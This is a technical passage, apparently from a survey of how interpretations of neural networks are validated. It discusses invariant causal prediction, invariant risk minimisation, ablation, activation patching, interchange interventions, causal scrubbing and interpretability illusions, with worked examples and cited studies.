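A related method, also from Grünwald and van Ommen, gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, learned from the data. It worked well in their experiments, but the power has to fit the problem. In the film review example, a fixed power of 0.4 would still leave odds of about 250 to one.

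*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) recommends combining the candidates instead of choosing one. Stacking weights the candidates so that their mixture predicts held-out cases as well as possible. For the fair coin, it gives the two wrong models about half the weight each, and the mixture assigns heads the correct probability of 0.5.

That is excellent for prediction, but the weights are not probabilities that each model is true. In the film review example, nearly equal weights could mean that the network uses both cues, but they are equally consistent with it using a third cue that happens to agree with each interpretation half the time.

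Researchers rarely know the true model, so they usually can't solve the problem by adding it to the candidates. A general "none of these" option needs a marginal likelihood like any other candidate. *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores* (2019) points out that researchers can rarely calculate the overall probability of the data without assuming that the listed hypotheses cover every possibility.

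A flexible catch-all is a practical substitute. For the disputed reviews, it could be "the network sides with B at some unknown rate", with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. If the network sides with B on 517 of 1,000 reviews, the catch-all beats B by about 50,000 to one. The researchers would learn that both interpretations are inadequate, although the catch-all describes no mechanism.

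Comparisons based on marginal likelihood can depend heavily on the prior. Fong and Holmes simulated 100 points from a sloping line and compared the correct model with a flat line. With a moderate prior on the slope, the marginal likelihood favoured the correct model. With an extremely broad prior, it favoured the flat line by about seven to one, because the correct model's early predictions were spread over implausibly steep slopes. Training each model on some of the data before scoring it removed the problem.

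When every candidate explanation is wrong, the most useful remedy in interpretability is to report how far each one is from the network, as well as which is closest. In most sciences nobody knows the true distribution, so researchers have to estimate misfit indirectly. Shmueli, for example, recommends using a good predictive model as a benchmark for how predictable something is. Interpretability researchers don't need such an estimate, because they can compute a network's exact output probabilities for any input.

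On the disputed reviews, B's average log loss is 0.707 and A's is 0.720. Assigning 50% to each label would score 0.693, so both interpretations do worse than guessing on the reviews meant to decide between them, even though B ranks ahead of A by nearly a million to one.

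## Predictions that stay accurate across environments

As the XOR example showed, an interpretation that is always right in one environment can be wrong every time in another. One way statisticians search for causes is to look for predictors whose relation to the target stays the same across environments. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) developed the best-known version of this method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*.

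### A cause and an effect as predictors

Suppose X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise
X₂ = Y + noise

All the variables are normally distributed with mean 0, and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. The environments differ only in the variance of X₁, which is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. An investigator who doesn't know the direction of the arrows wants to find the causes of Y. The table gives the best linear prediction of Y from each set of predictors, with its expected squared error.

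| Predictors | Best prediction, environment 1 | Error | Best prediction, environment 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| X₁ | X₁ | 1 | X₁ | 1 |
| X₂ | (2/3)X₂ | 0.67 | (5/6)X₂ | 0.83 |
| X₁ and X₂ | (1/2)X₁ + (1/2)X₂ | 0.5 | (1/2)X₁ + (1/2)X₂ | 0.5 |

In both environments, the effect X₂ predicts Y better than the cause X₁ does, so X₂ would score better on a held-out test. But the best coefficient for X₂ depends on the variance of X₁. If that variance is v, the coefficient is (v + 1)/(v + 2), because Y accounts for a larger share of the variation in X₂ when X₁ varies more. If the coefficient 2/3 were learned in the first environment and used where X₁ has variance 100, its mean squared error would be about 11.7, while the rule based on X₁ would still have an error of 1.

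The change is fairly easy to detect. With 100 cases from each environment, the two coefficients for X₂ would typically differ by almost three standard errors.

### The procedure and its guarantee

ICP has three steps:

1. For every set of candidate predictors, including the empty set, test whether its relation to Y is the same in every environment. In a linear model, this means the same coefficients and the same residual variance.
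2. Discard every set that fails the test at significance level α.
3. Return the variables that all the remaining sets have in common.

In the example, the empty set fails because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, and {X₂} fails because its coefficient changes. {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} both pass, and their intersection is {X₁}, the true cause.

The intersection matters because {X₁, X₂} predicts best and is stable in both environments, yet it includes X₂, which is an effect of Y. The pair is stable only because neither environment changes how X₂ depends on Y. If a third environment raised the variance of the noise in X₂ to 3, the best prediction there would be (3/4)X₁ + (1/4)X₂, and the pair would also be unstable.

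Let S* be the set of direct causes of Y and Ŝ the set that ICP returns. If the relation between Y and its direct causes is the same in every environment, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

This guarantee holds because the true set passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it passes, the intersection contains only members of the true set. Unlike with the K candidate interpretations earlier, the investigator doesn't need to correct for the number of sets searched, because only the test of the true set has to be correct.

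The guarantee of invariant causal prediction (ICP) limits the risk of naming a variable that isn't a cause, but not the risk of missing one that is, so naming no causes always satisfies it. If all the data come from one environment, the empty set passes ICP's test and ICP names no causes. An ordinary in-distribution test has the same limitation however many cases it includes, because they are all drawn from a single environment.

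### When it finds every cause

For linear models with normal noise, Peters and colleagues proved that ICP can identify all the direct causes of Y if the environments include an undisturbed one and meet any of these conditions:

- for each variable other than Y, some environment fixes that variable alone at a value different from its usual mean
- for each variable other than Y, some environment changes the mean or variance of that variable's noise alone
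- one environment changes the noise of all the variables other than Y at once, by independent random amounts.

The investigator doesn't need to know which variables an environment disturbed. A single disturbance can be enough for ICP to identify all the causes of Y. This works for almost any values of the coefficients if the disturbance acts on a cause that every other cause influences directly and that influences none of the others. In the example, X₁ is the only cause, so changing its variance was enough.

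The condition about the usual mean rules out unlucky cancellations. Suppose Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + noise, where A has the same variance as the noise in B. Fixing either A or B at its mean of 0 leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. The empty set then passes the invariance test, so ICP identifies no causes of Y, although A and B are both causes.

### Predicting the effects of deleting genes

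Peters and colleagues tried the method on measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. They treated 160 samples of normal yeast as one environment and pooled 1,479 strains, each with a single gene deleted, into another. For each target gene, they selected ten candidate causes and tested sets of up to three. They then checked each predicted cause against the strain missing that cause, which they had kept out of the analysis. They counted a prediction as correct if the deletion pushed the target's activity into the most extreme 1% at either end of its normal range.

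ICP made eight statistically significant predictions that could be checked, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, so it would get at least six of eight right about once in 70,000 tries. Only one or two of the top eight predictions from each rival method were correct. But ICP's advantage depended on a strict requirement that some set of predictors fit well. When the researchers relaxed it, 9 of 21 predictions were correct.

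This is good evidence that stability across environments can reveal causes, because the deletions tested the predictions independently. But the method found very few of the roughly 800,000 gene pairs in the data that show an effect by the same criterion, though many of these effects will be indirect or due to chance.

### When the assumptions fail

Most violations of the assumptions behind invariant causal prediction (ICP) make it return no variables rather than wrong ones. ICP returns only the variables shared by every set that passes its invariance test. If the environments differ too little, or there is too little data to detect the differences, many sets pass and they have fewer variables in common.

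Hidden common causes have the opposite effect on the tests. Suppose X = N + H and Y = X + H + noise, where H is unobserved. If H has variance 1 in both environments, and N has variance 1 in one and 4 in the other, the coefficient for predicting Y from X falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so {X} fails. The empty set also fails because the variance of Y changes, so ICP rejects the whole model. Peters and colleagues describe a weaker test that handles this case by searching for a coefficient γ that gives Y − γX the same distribution in every environment. Here only the true value, 1, does so. The search is much harder to compute because ordinary regression no longer finds the coefficient.

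An environment can also alter the target's own mechanism. If the noise in Y had variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, {X₁} would fail even though its coefficient stayed 1. When this happens in only a few environments, the investigator can accept any set that is stable in all but a fixed number of the environments.

How an investigator divides the data matters too. Peters and colleagues also applied ICP to records of 4,739 American pupils to find out what influences whether they complete a university degree. They split the pupils by distance to the nearest four-year college, which was settled before the outcome. Splitting them by later income would be invalid, because a degree affects income.

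Stable relations that are not causal are a problem mainly for people who don't take the intersection of all the stable sets of predictors. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in different populations from two causes and two symptoms. If one symptom depends on the disease in the same way in every population, adding it to the causes makes the predictor more accurate and keeps it stable, but the data would not show that the symptom is an effect of the disease.

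### Nonlinear relations and near-duplicates

A linear test can give the wrong answer when the true relation is nonlinear. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) gives a case where Y depends on the difference between the squares of its two causes. A linear model that predicts Y from those causes is unstable across environments, but one that predicts Y from a variable further upstream is stable, so ICP returns an indirect cause. In another of the paper's examples, the only stable linear model uses an effect of Y as a predictor.

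The general version tests whether Y is independent of the environment given the predictors. No known test of this has both a reliable false-alarm rate and the power to detect a wide range of violations. In simulations, a fairly robust choice was to fit one flexible model to all the data and compare its errors between environments. This method can still miss violations. For example, if the slope is 2 in one environment and −1 in the other, the pooled slope can be 0.5, and the errors can then have the same distribution in both.

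Heinze-Deml and colleagues applied the nonlinear method to national fertility rates, with continents as environments and nine candidate causes. Three sets passed:

- mortality of children under five
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per capita.

No variable appears in all three sets, so their intersection is empty. But every set contains one of the two mortality rates, which are so closely correlated that either can replace the other. Heinze-Deml and colleagues call such a group a defining set. With the same confidence as before, at least one of its members is a cause, though the data don't show which.

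They also predicted how fertility had changed between 1973 and 2008 in countries on a continent left out of the analysis. Their intervals, meant to contain the true change at least 80% of the time, did so for 88% of countries. Intervals from a standard machine learning model that used all nine variables did so for 61%. Stability therefore improved the uncertainty estimates, partly by widening the intervals.

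### A posterior over stable sets

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, replace the separate tests with a posterior probability for each set. The posterior is proportional to

prior × product over all cases of g(y | x) / pₑ(y | x),

where x contains only the predictors in the set. The model g is fitted to all the environments together, and pₑ is fitted to environment e alone. If the relation is the same everywhere, g and pₑ agree and the ratio stays near 1. For {X₂} in the example, each case multiplies the product by about 0.98 on average. After 1,000 cases, split equally between the environments, it is typically below one in a billion.

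When several sets are stable, the posterior is spread over them. For example, if {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} are both stable, the posterior is divided between them, which correctly indicates that X₁ belongs in the set and that X₂ may or may not. Wu and colleagues proved that if exactly one set is stable, its probability approaches 1 with more cases and environments, and does so faster when the environments differ more.

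If no set is stable, however, the posterior concentrates on the one that comes closest, so a set can have a probability near 1 without being stable. This is the problem of misspecified candidates again. ICP can reject every set, in which case the investigator at least learns that something is wrong.

The Bayesian method finds more causes than ICP. On an updated version of the yeast data, Wu and colleagues used a fast approximation that searches all 6,169 candidate genes instead of a shortlist of ten. It made 371 correct predictions, compared with 67 for ICP, and a larger share of its checkable predictions were correct.

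### Invariant risk minimisation

ICP chooses among variables that someone has already defined, which is little use for images or text. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns the variables as well. It looks for a representation φ of the input and a predictor w on top of it that

minimise the total error over all environments,
subject to w being the best predictor from φ(x) in each environment separately.

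In the X₁, X₂ example, IRM and ICP give different answers. Both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} satisfy IRM's constraint, and IRM then selects {X₁, X₂} because it has the lower error. This set includes the effect, X₂, because IRM removes only the correlations that vary among its training environments. If a new environment raised the variance of the noise in X₂ to 9, the error of the predictor that uses both variables would rise from 0.5 to 2.5, while the error from X₁ alone would still be 1.

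IRM can also succeed where ICP finds no predictors. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, describes a version of the example in which the variance of the noise in Y changes between environments along with the variance of X₁. ICP rejects every set of predictors, because even the errors from X₁ have a different variance in each environment. For squared error, IRM requires only that the best coefficients stay the same, so X₁ qualifies.

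In practice, IRM has been disappointing. Lopez-Paz acknowledges limited evidence that it improved on ordinary training, which minimises average error. One reason is that a label carries only a few bits of information, too little to determine which mechanism produced it. Another is that the optimisation problem is so hard that researchers have to use approximations.

### Invariance against likelihood

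Lopez-Paz nonetheless defends the principle behind IRM in "Against All Likelihood" (November 2026), which proposes judging a statement by whether it holds across relevant changes of circumstances, instead of by its probability under one distribution. If a training corpus repeated "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, a language model would assign the sentence a high probability, but a person would reject it because atlases, newspapers and teachers all contradict it.

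The proposal draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that objective facts are those that stay the same under all admissible transformations. Lopez-Paz accepts that there is no general recipe for deciding which transformations are admissible, and that people have to revise the list as they learn more. This choice affects the running example, where {X₁, X₂} counts as invariant until someone thinks of an environment that disturbs X₂.

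For language models, Lopez-Paz suggests asking the same question from several perspectives, such as those of different medical specialists, and keeping only what the answers have in common. The essay does not test this procedure. Lopez-Paz also notes that the perspectives all come from one model and may share the errors of its training data. Agreement between them would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

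### Do causes predict better in new places?

If causal relations are the stable ones, we might expect predictors based on causes to do better in new environments. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 tasks that included predicting income, diabetes and hospital deaths. Each task had data from different groups, places or conditions, so they could train a model on some and test it on others. Using published research, they labelled the features that almost certainly influence the outcome as causal, and added a broader set of arguably causal ones.

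In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were at least as accurate in new environments as models restricted to causal features, allowing for sampling error. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. In all five tasks whose data included known effects of the outcome, adding those effects as features improved predictions. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and four related methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) was run on six tasks and selected any features as causes in only one.

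In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined the three datasets with the largest gaps. Many of the features labelled causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between environments, while many of the other features were stable. They conclude that either the labels were wrong or hidden variables were interfering. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of the theory, but it also supports the experiment's practical lesson, because experts had carefully chosen these features as causes and many of them still didn't have a stable relation to the outcome.

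Under the theory, the causal rule has the smallest worst-case error when environments can change the predictors by any amount, but it need not predict best in most environments. In the X₁, X₂ example, suppose the noise in X₂ has variance w in a new environment. The rule (1/2)X₁ + (1/2)X₂ then has an error of (1 + w)/4, while the causal rule has an error of 1. The causal rule is better only if w is above 3. For milder changes, using the effect X₂ as well gives a smaller error.

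A few labelled cases from the new environment can help choose between such rules. Kostin and colleagues proved that, for linear regression, the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the rules' errors. Simple cross-validation may need a number proportional to 1/Δ². For a gap of 0.01, these rates give about 100 and 10,000 cases, ignoring constant factors. If the gap is too small for the number of cases available, no method can choose reliably.

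Accuracy in one new environment is ambiguous evidence for an interpretation, because an account that includes a stable by-product of the mechanism can score higher there than an account of the mechanism alone. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) instead tests whether the relation between the predictors and the outcome has changed.

### From variables to network components

An investigator could apply ICP to a neural network by using prompt distributions, such as film reviews, legal contracts and computer code, as the environments. The candidate predictors would be component activations, and the target would be a later activation or an output logit. The consequences described here are derived from ICP's definitions, not from experiments.

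Some of the assumptions are easier to satisfy in a neural network than in biology. Changing the prompts cannot alter the rule that computes the target. The investigator also knows which components come after the target, so they can exclude effects like X₂ from the start. But the choice of prompts must not depend on the target or anything it influences. For example, someone studying refusal could not use the prompts the model refused as one environment and the prompts it answered as another.

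ICP could be useful within a single layer. Suppose the target depends on component a but not on component b, and the two are closely correlated in film reviews but unrelated in contracts. Reviews alone might never show which one the target depends on. When ICP uses both environments, {b} fails while {a} and {a, b} pass, so it correctly returns a.

Components left out of the analysis are a more serious problem, because they act as hidden common causes. If the target is a + c and the investigator considers only a, the best coefficient is 1 + cov(a, c)/var(a). Both a and c depend on the same prompt, so their covariance will probably differ between reviews and contracts. The coefficient then changes even though the true weight on a is still 1. Since the investigator can run as many prompts as they like, a test for any change at all would eventually reject almost any small circuit. Measuring the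 size of the change would be more informative.

Changing the prompt also cannot identify which layer matters. In a network where each layer depends only on the one before, the complete second or third layer is enough to determine every activation after it. Both layers therefore pass the test in every environment, provided the test allows for nonlinear relations. They share no components, so the intersection of all passing sets is empty. The conditions for finding every cause require disturbing individual variables, whereas a new prompt changes only the input and leaves every component's rule in place. For the same reason, new prompts cannot distinguish the two XOR formulas.

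ICP cannot distinguish a node from its exact copy, even within one layer. Suppose b equals a on every prompt, as with the two internal nodes that copied X in the earlier example. Then a and b have the same relation to the target, whichever prompts the investigator chooses. The sets {a} and {b} both pass, and their intersection is empty. ICP can establish at most the defining set {a, b}, meaning that the target depends on at least one of them.

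With enough data, an investigator can distinguish a variable a from a near-copy b. Suppose a has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, the target is a plus independent noise of variance 1, and b is a plus independent noise of variance 0.01. Regressing the target on b gives a coefficient of 0.990 in the first environment and 0.998 in the second. That difference would reach three standard errors with about 200,000 prompts from each environment, which is feasible for a network though not for most experiments on people. If b is an exact copy, the difference is zero, and the investigator would have to change a directly while leaving b alone to tell them apart.

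## Predicting the effects of interventions

A held-out test can pair each input with an intervention on the neural network. For example, an investigator can change one activation while leaving a nearly identical one unchanged. The investigator then uses the interpretation to predict the altered network's output, and the score is the share of pairs predicted correctly.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats such evaluations as a sampling problem, in which one draws an input and an intervention, computes a score with fixed limits, and estimates the average score over all such draws. The earlier bounds on the error rate therefore still apply, but only to pairs drawn in the same way. In the paper's experiments, which include GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects, the results were sensitive to how the interventions were drawn.

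### Removing a component

Ablation removes whatever a component contributes. If an interpretation leaves a component out, ablating it should not affect the behaviour. Researchers do this in three ways:

- zero ablation sets the activation to 0
- mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset
- resampling ablation copies its value from a randomly chosen input.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can give different results. Suppose an activation is 10 on every prompt and the next step subtracts 10. The activation carries no information about the prompt, but zero ablation shifts the output by 10. Now suppose another activation is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the next step squares it, so the output is always 1. Mean ablation sets the activation to 0, a value it never takes, and changes the output to 0. Resampling leaves the output at 1.

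*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends resampling because people who say that a component doesn't matter usually mean that it carries no relevant information, not that the network would work with any number in its place.

### Patching from another run

Activation patching runs a model on one prompt while replacing some of its activations with those from a second, chosen prompt. For example, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A researcher runs the model on this prompt but sets one component's activation to its value on a prompt where the answer is "John". If the model now favours "John", that component can shift the choice between the names. The second prompt partly determines what the test measures. *MIB* points out that if the second prompt replaced a name with a random one,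 the task would become choosing the right name over a random name.

To test a whole circuit, researchers can patch everything outside it. Let m be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the second prompt's answer. *MIB* defines

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full network) − m(empty)),

where "empty" means that every component is patched. If m is 3 for the full network, −3 for the empty circuit and 2.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 5.4/6 = 0.9.

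Faithfulness can exceed 1, because some components reduce how strongly the network favours the correct answer, and a circuit that omits them may favour it more than the full network does. *MIB* therefore reports two summaries over a range of circuit sizes. The first increases with faithfulness, and the second measures how far faithfulness is from 1 in either direction. The second is more relevant to mechanism, since a circuit that outperforms the network is not an accurate account of it.

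In the benchmark's comparisons, methods that estimate each component's effect or learn which components to keep produced the best circuits. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activations, was the best method for locating an algorithm's variables. Sparse autoencoder features did no better there than single neurons. DAS has an advantage on this task because it trains on swaps like the ones in the test, while autoencoders learn without them. The benchmark also has a private test set to check generalisation, whose indirect-object prompts use names and objects absent from the public data.

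Joshi and colleagues warn against calling a set of components "the" mechanism just because patching it changes the output, since other pathways might have the same effect. They support testing in both directions, by restoring a component's normal activation in a disrupted run and by disrupting that activation in a normal run.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests what an activation represents as well as whether it matters. It uses a base input x, a source input x′ and an alignment map that matches a variable V of the proposed algorithm to activations h_V. The experimenter runs the network on the base input but gives h_V its value from the source, then makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Over n pairs,

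IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[Net(xᵢ; h_V ← h_V(x′ᵢ)) = Alg(xᵢ; V ← V(x′ᵢ))],

where 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. This is a practical version of the consistency condition for causal abstraction.

Interchange interventions can distinguish the two XOR formulas. Suppose a network uses the "not both" formula, (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), and activation h holds the value of (a OR b). The base input is (0,0) and the source input is (1,1), and the network normally outputs 0 for both. Replacing h in the base run with its value from the source run changes h from 0 to 1. NOT (a AND b) keeps its base value of 1, so the network outputs 1, as the "not both" interpretation predicts. Under the "one without the other" formula, the intermediate variables are 0 on both inputs, so swapping them changes nothing and the predicted output is 0.

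There are 16 possible pairs of base and source, and the correct interpretation predicts the result for all of them. A rival interpretation that matches h to (a AND NOT b) predicts 10 correctly, or 62.5%, which is weak because always answering 1 would be right on 9. But the rival scores 100% if the test includes only pairs where the base is (0,1) and the source has at least one input on. A test of interventions can be as uninformative as a test of ordinary inputs if it leaves out the cases where the interpretations disagree.

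The comparison also requires a fixed alignment map. Without one, several algorithms can reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, as the exhaustive search of small logic-gate networks showed.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing replaces a network's activations with activations from other inputs that the interpretation treats as equivalent. The interpretation implies that these replacements will not change the network's behaviour. In one of Redwood Research's examples, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, D checks whether at least one of those two is, and C doesn't matter.

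The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so copying A's activation between those runs should not reduce performance. C can take its activation from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output, randomly choosing replacements consistent with the hypothesis and making them throughout the network in the same run. The score is the share of performance the network retains, where 100% is its normal loss and 0% is its loss when the correct labels are shuffled.

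Redwood Research tested a hypothesis about three attention heads in a small transformer that judges whether parentheses are balanced. An account of how two of the heads worked recovered 88% of the model's performance, while an account of all three recovered 72%. In a two-layer language model, a simple account of induction heads recovered only 35%, but one that allowed information to flow through additional routes recovered 86%.

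A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as a single step permits no replacements, so it always scores 100%. The score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how specific the hypothesis is.

Scrubbing also cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the dataset, because they permit the same replacements. An incomplete account can pass the test as well. If the network uses a rule of thumb that other components sometimes suppress, an account that omits the suppression may seem to explain all of the network's performance.

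Buck Shlegeris, who co-developed the method, later wrote that the team had abandoned interpretability research because of the method's negative results. He also suggested that others had little incentive to adopt a test that made their explanations look bad.

### When the alignment map does the work

A sufficiently flexible alignment map can make both XOR formulas pass on the same layer. Suppose the layer still holds a and b separately, and later layers combine them. For the "not both" formula, a map can relabel each activation pattern with the values of (a OR b) and NOT (a AND b), plus a tag that identifies the input. After the swap from (1,1) into (0,0), both variables are 1. The map has to turn these labels back into activations, and it can produce a pattern close to the one for (0,1), which makes the later layers output 1.

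A second map can label the same patterns with the variables of the "one without the other" formula. Under this map, the swap leaves both variables at 0, so the map returns the pattern for (0,0) and the output is 0. Each formula has an IIA of 1 under its own map. The score depends mostly on the map, because the layer only has to preserve information about the input and the later layers only have to be able to produce each output.

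The theorem by Sutter and colleagues generalises this. It assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer
- every layer has some activation pattern that leads to each possible output
- the network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order
- the network and the algorithm give the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

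The second assumption can fail. If a layer holds only the variables of the "not both" formula, it represents (0,1) and (1,0) identically, so no map can recover (a AND NOT b) from it. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely keep different inputs distinct.

They also trained such maps and measured IIA on held-out swaps. The algorithm for the indirect-object task had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the two names. With a flexible nonlinear map, IIA reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear map, IIA came close to 100% only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it roughly followed the model's accuracy as the model trained.

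The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data. In one experiment, the learned map scored poorly when the test prompts used names absent from its training data. Another algorithm, which stores the first object in a same-or-different task, scored near 50% under every kind of map. The researchers think their nonlinear map was too small for this algorithm. Tests on new names and on random networks can therefore expose some meaningless alignments, but neither determines how complicated a legitimate map may be.

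### Dormant pathways and backups

Even a linear map can be misleading. Consider a network with three hidden units and an input x:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃.

In ordinary runs, the output comes entirely from h₃. Suppose an investigator instead swaps the direction h₁ + h₂. Moving this sum from its base value x to its source value x′ adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the two units. The output becomes

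2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′.

The investigator would expect this result if the network read x from that direction, so IIA is 1 on any number of held-out pairs. But h₁ has no connection to the output, and h₂ is always 0 in ordinary runs. The swap has activated a dormant pathway through h₂. Copying the full activations of h₁ and h₂ from the source exposes the mistake, because h₂ stays at 0 and the output remains x.

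Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described this kind of "interpretability illusion" in 2023 and reported examples in language models. Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied that intuitively good explanations can also meet the first paper's definition of an illusion, and that the practical examples resulted from how the directions were trained and evaluated. The reply is a reason to be careful about calling an explanation an illusion, but the three-unit network still shows that a perfect IIA doesn't guarantee that ordinary runs use the direction.

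Conversely, ablation can make an important component look irrelevant. Suppose A = x, B = x − A, and the output is A + B. Ordinarily, B is 0 and A supplies the whole output. Setting A to 0 makes B equal to x, so the output does not change. An investigator who correctly understood the ordinary mechanism could therefore wrongly predict that removing A would break the behaviour. Holding B at its usual value of 0 while ablating A reveals A's contribution, because the output then falls to 0.

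In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated an attention layer of a language model, later layers compensated. They called this kind of self-repair the "Hydra effect". GPT-2's indirect-object circuit also has backup heads that take over when the main ones are ablated. A weak ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a component normally does nothing.

### Circuits that are not specific to their task

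Ablating a circuit can damage performance on a task as predicted even if the circuit is not very specific to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied this using six tasks, including addition and science questions, and five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. The units selected in at least half of the examples formed the task's circuit. They then set these units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 held-out examples. They did this with large components, namely attention heads and MLP blocks (the other main part of each layer), and again with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

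| | Large components | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of large components were consistent across examples, and on most tasks ablating them did more damage than ablating random components of the same kind and number. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. In one Llama model, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, which may do general-purpose work that every task needs. Compared only with random components, the circuits would look like good accounts of each task, so other tasks' circuits are a better baseline.

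Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. The circuits were also not reliable on every task, since ablating the circuit for indirect objects did not change accuracy.

The circuits also depended on how the researchers estimated effects. At the level of large components, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Two methods found circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the circuits one of those methods found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

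### How papers describe the evidence

Joshi and colleagues studied 186 claims and found that 41% were worded one causal level above the method used, and 12% were worded two levels above it. A typical one-level gap was describing a patching result as "the circuit", which can imply that no other circuit exists.

These percentages are uncertain. The sample was not random, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the initial classifications under human oversight. When seven language models independently classified the same claims, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Their agreement about the wording was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The instructions for classifying claims also treated "encodes" as counterfactual, while the paper's checklist for researchers treats it as a claim of association.

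In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited papers for the assumptions that connect a score to a causal conclusion. For patching, these include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway and that the patch does not activate dormant ones. None of the ten papers in the main audit had a section dedicated to such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, and three more partly did so.

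A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no section dedicated to assumptions, but its two coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they could not have known what sections the papers contained. They also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26). The audit of ten papers is better evidence because it included a search of the main text, though it relied on a single coder and a deliberately chosen sample. A paper can also state its assumptions clearly without giving them their own section.

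Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and how they identified the cause. They also want the paper to list its assumptions and explain how the conclusions would change if those assumptions failed. For each assumption, the paper should give a test or sensitivity analysis, or say what finding would count against it. This would let readers see which alternatives a weak experiment had left open, though it would not make the experiment stronger.

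### Standards that require more than a score

Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a three-stage procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate:

1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it on new networks.
2. **Intervene.** Change the mechanism directly, use controls for other explanations, and measure how the effect varies with the size of the change.
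3. **Validate.** Test whether the claim holds under out-of-distribution conditions without readjusting the method's settings.

Bugaud applied this procedure to a mechanism in simple recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. On 300 new networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they covered 92% of the true cases. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds, so the procedure can reject claims. Interventions on the proposed mechanism had the expected effect in all 393 cases. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

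Registering predictions in advance prevents investigators from choosing a hypothesis to fit the test results. Testing many networks also shows whether a mechanism is common or specific to one training run. But two interpretations would both pass if they predicted the same results at all three stages. The demonstration also covers only one mechanism in one type of network.

An axiomatic approach by Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, instead requires an interpretation to match the network at every step. It uses one function, α, to translate activations into the interpretation's symbols, and another, γ, to translate symbols back into activations. Four conditions must hold at each step i, on all but a fraction ε of inputs:

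1. If the interpretation runs by itself up to step i, its symbols match the network's translated activations.
2. If step i of the interpretation starts from the network's translated activations, its result matches the network's next translated activations.
3. If the interpretation replaces the network up to step i and the network finishes the computation, the output stays the same.
4. If the interpretation replaces only step i, the output stays the same.

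Researchers can estimate ε from the share of test inputs that violate each condition and calculate an ordinary confidence interval for the estimate. Conditions 1 and 3 are necessary because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole interpretation could be wrong on as many as 20%.

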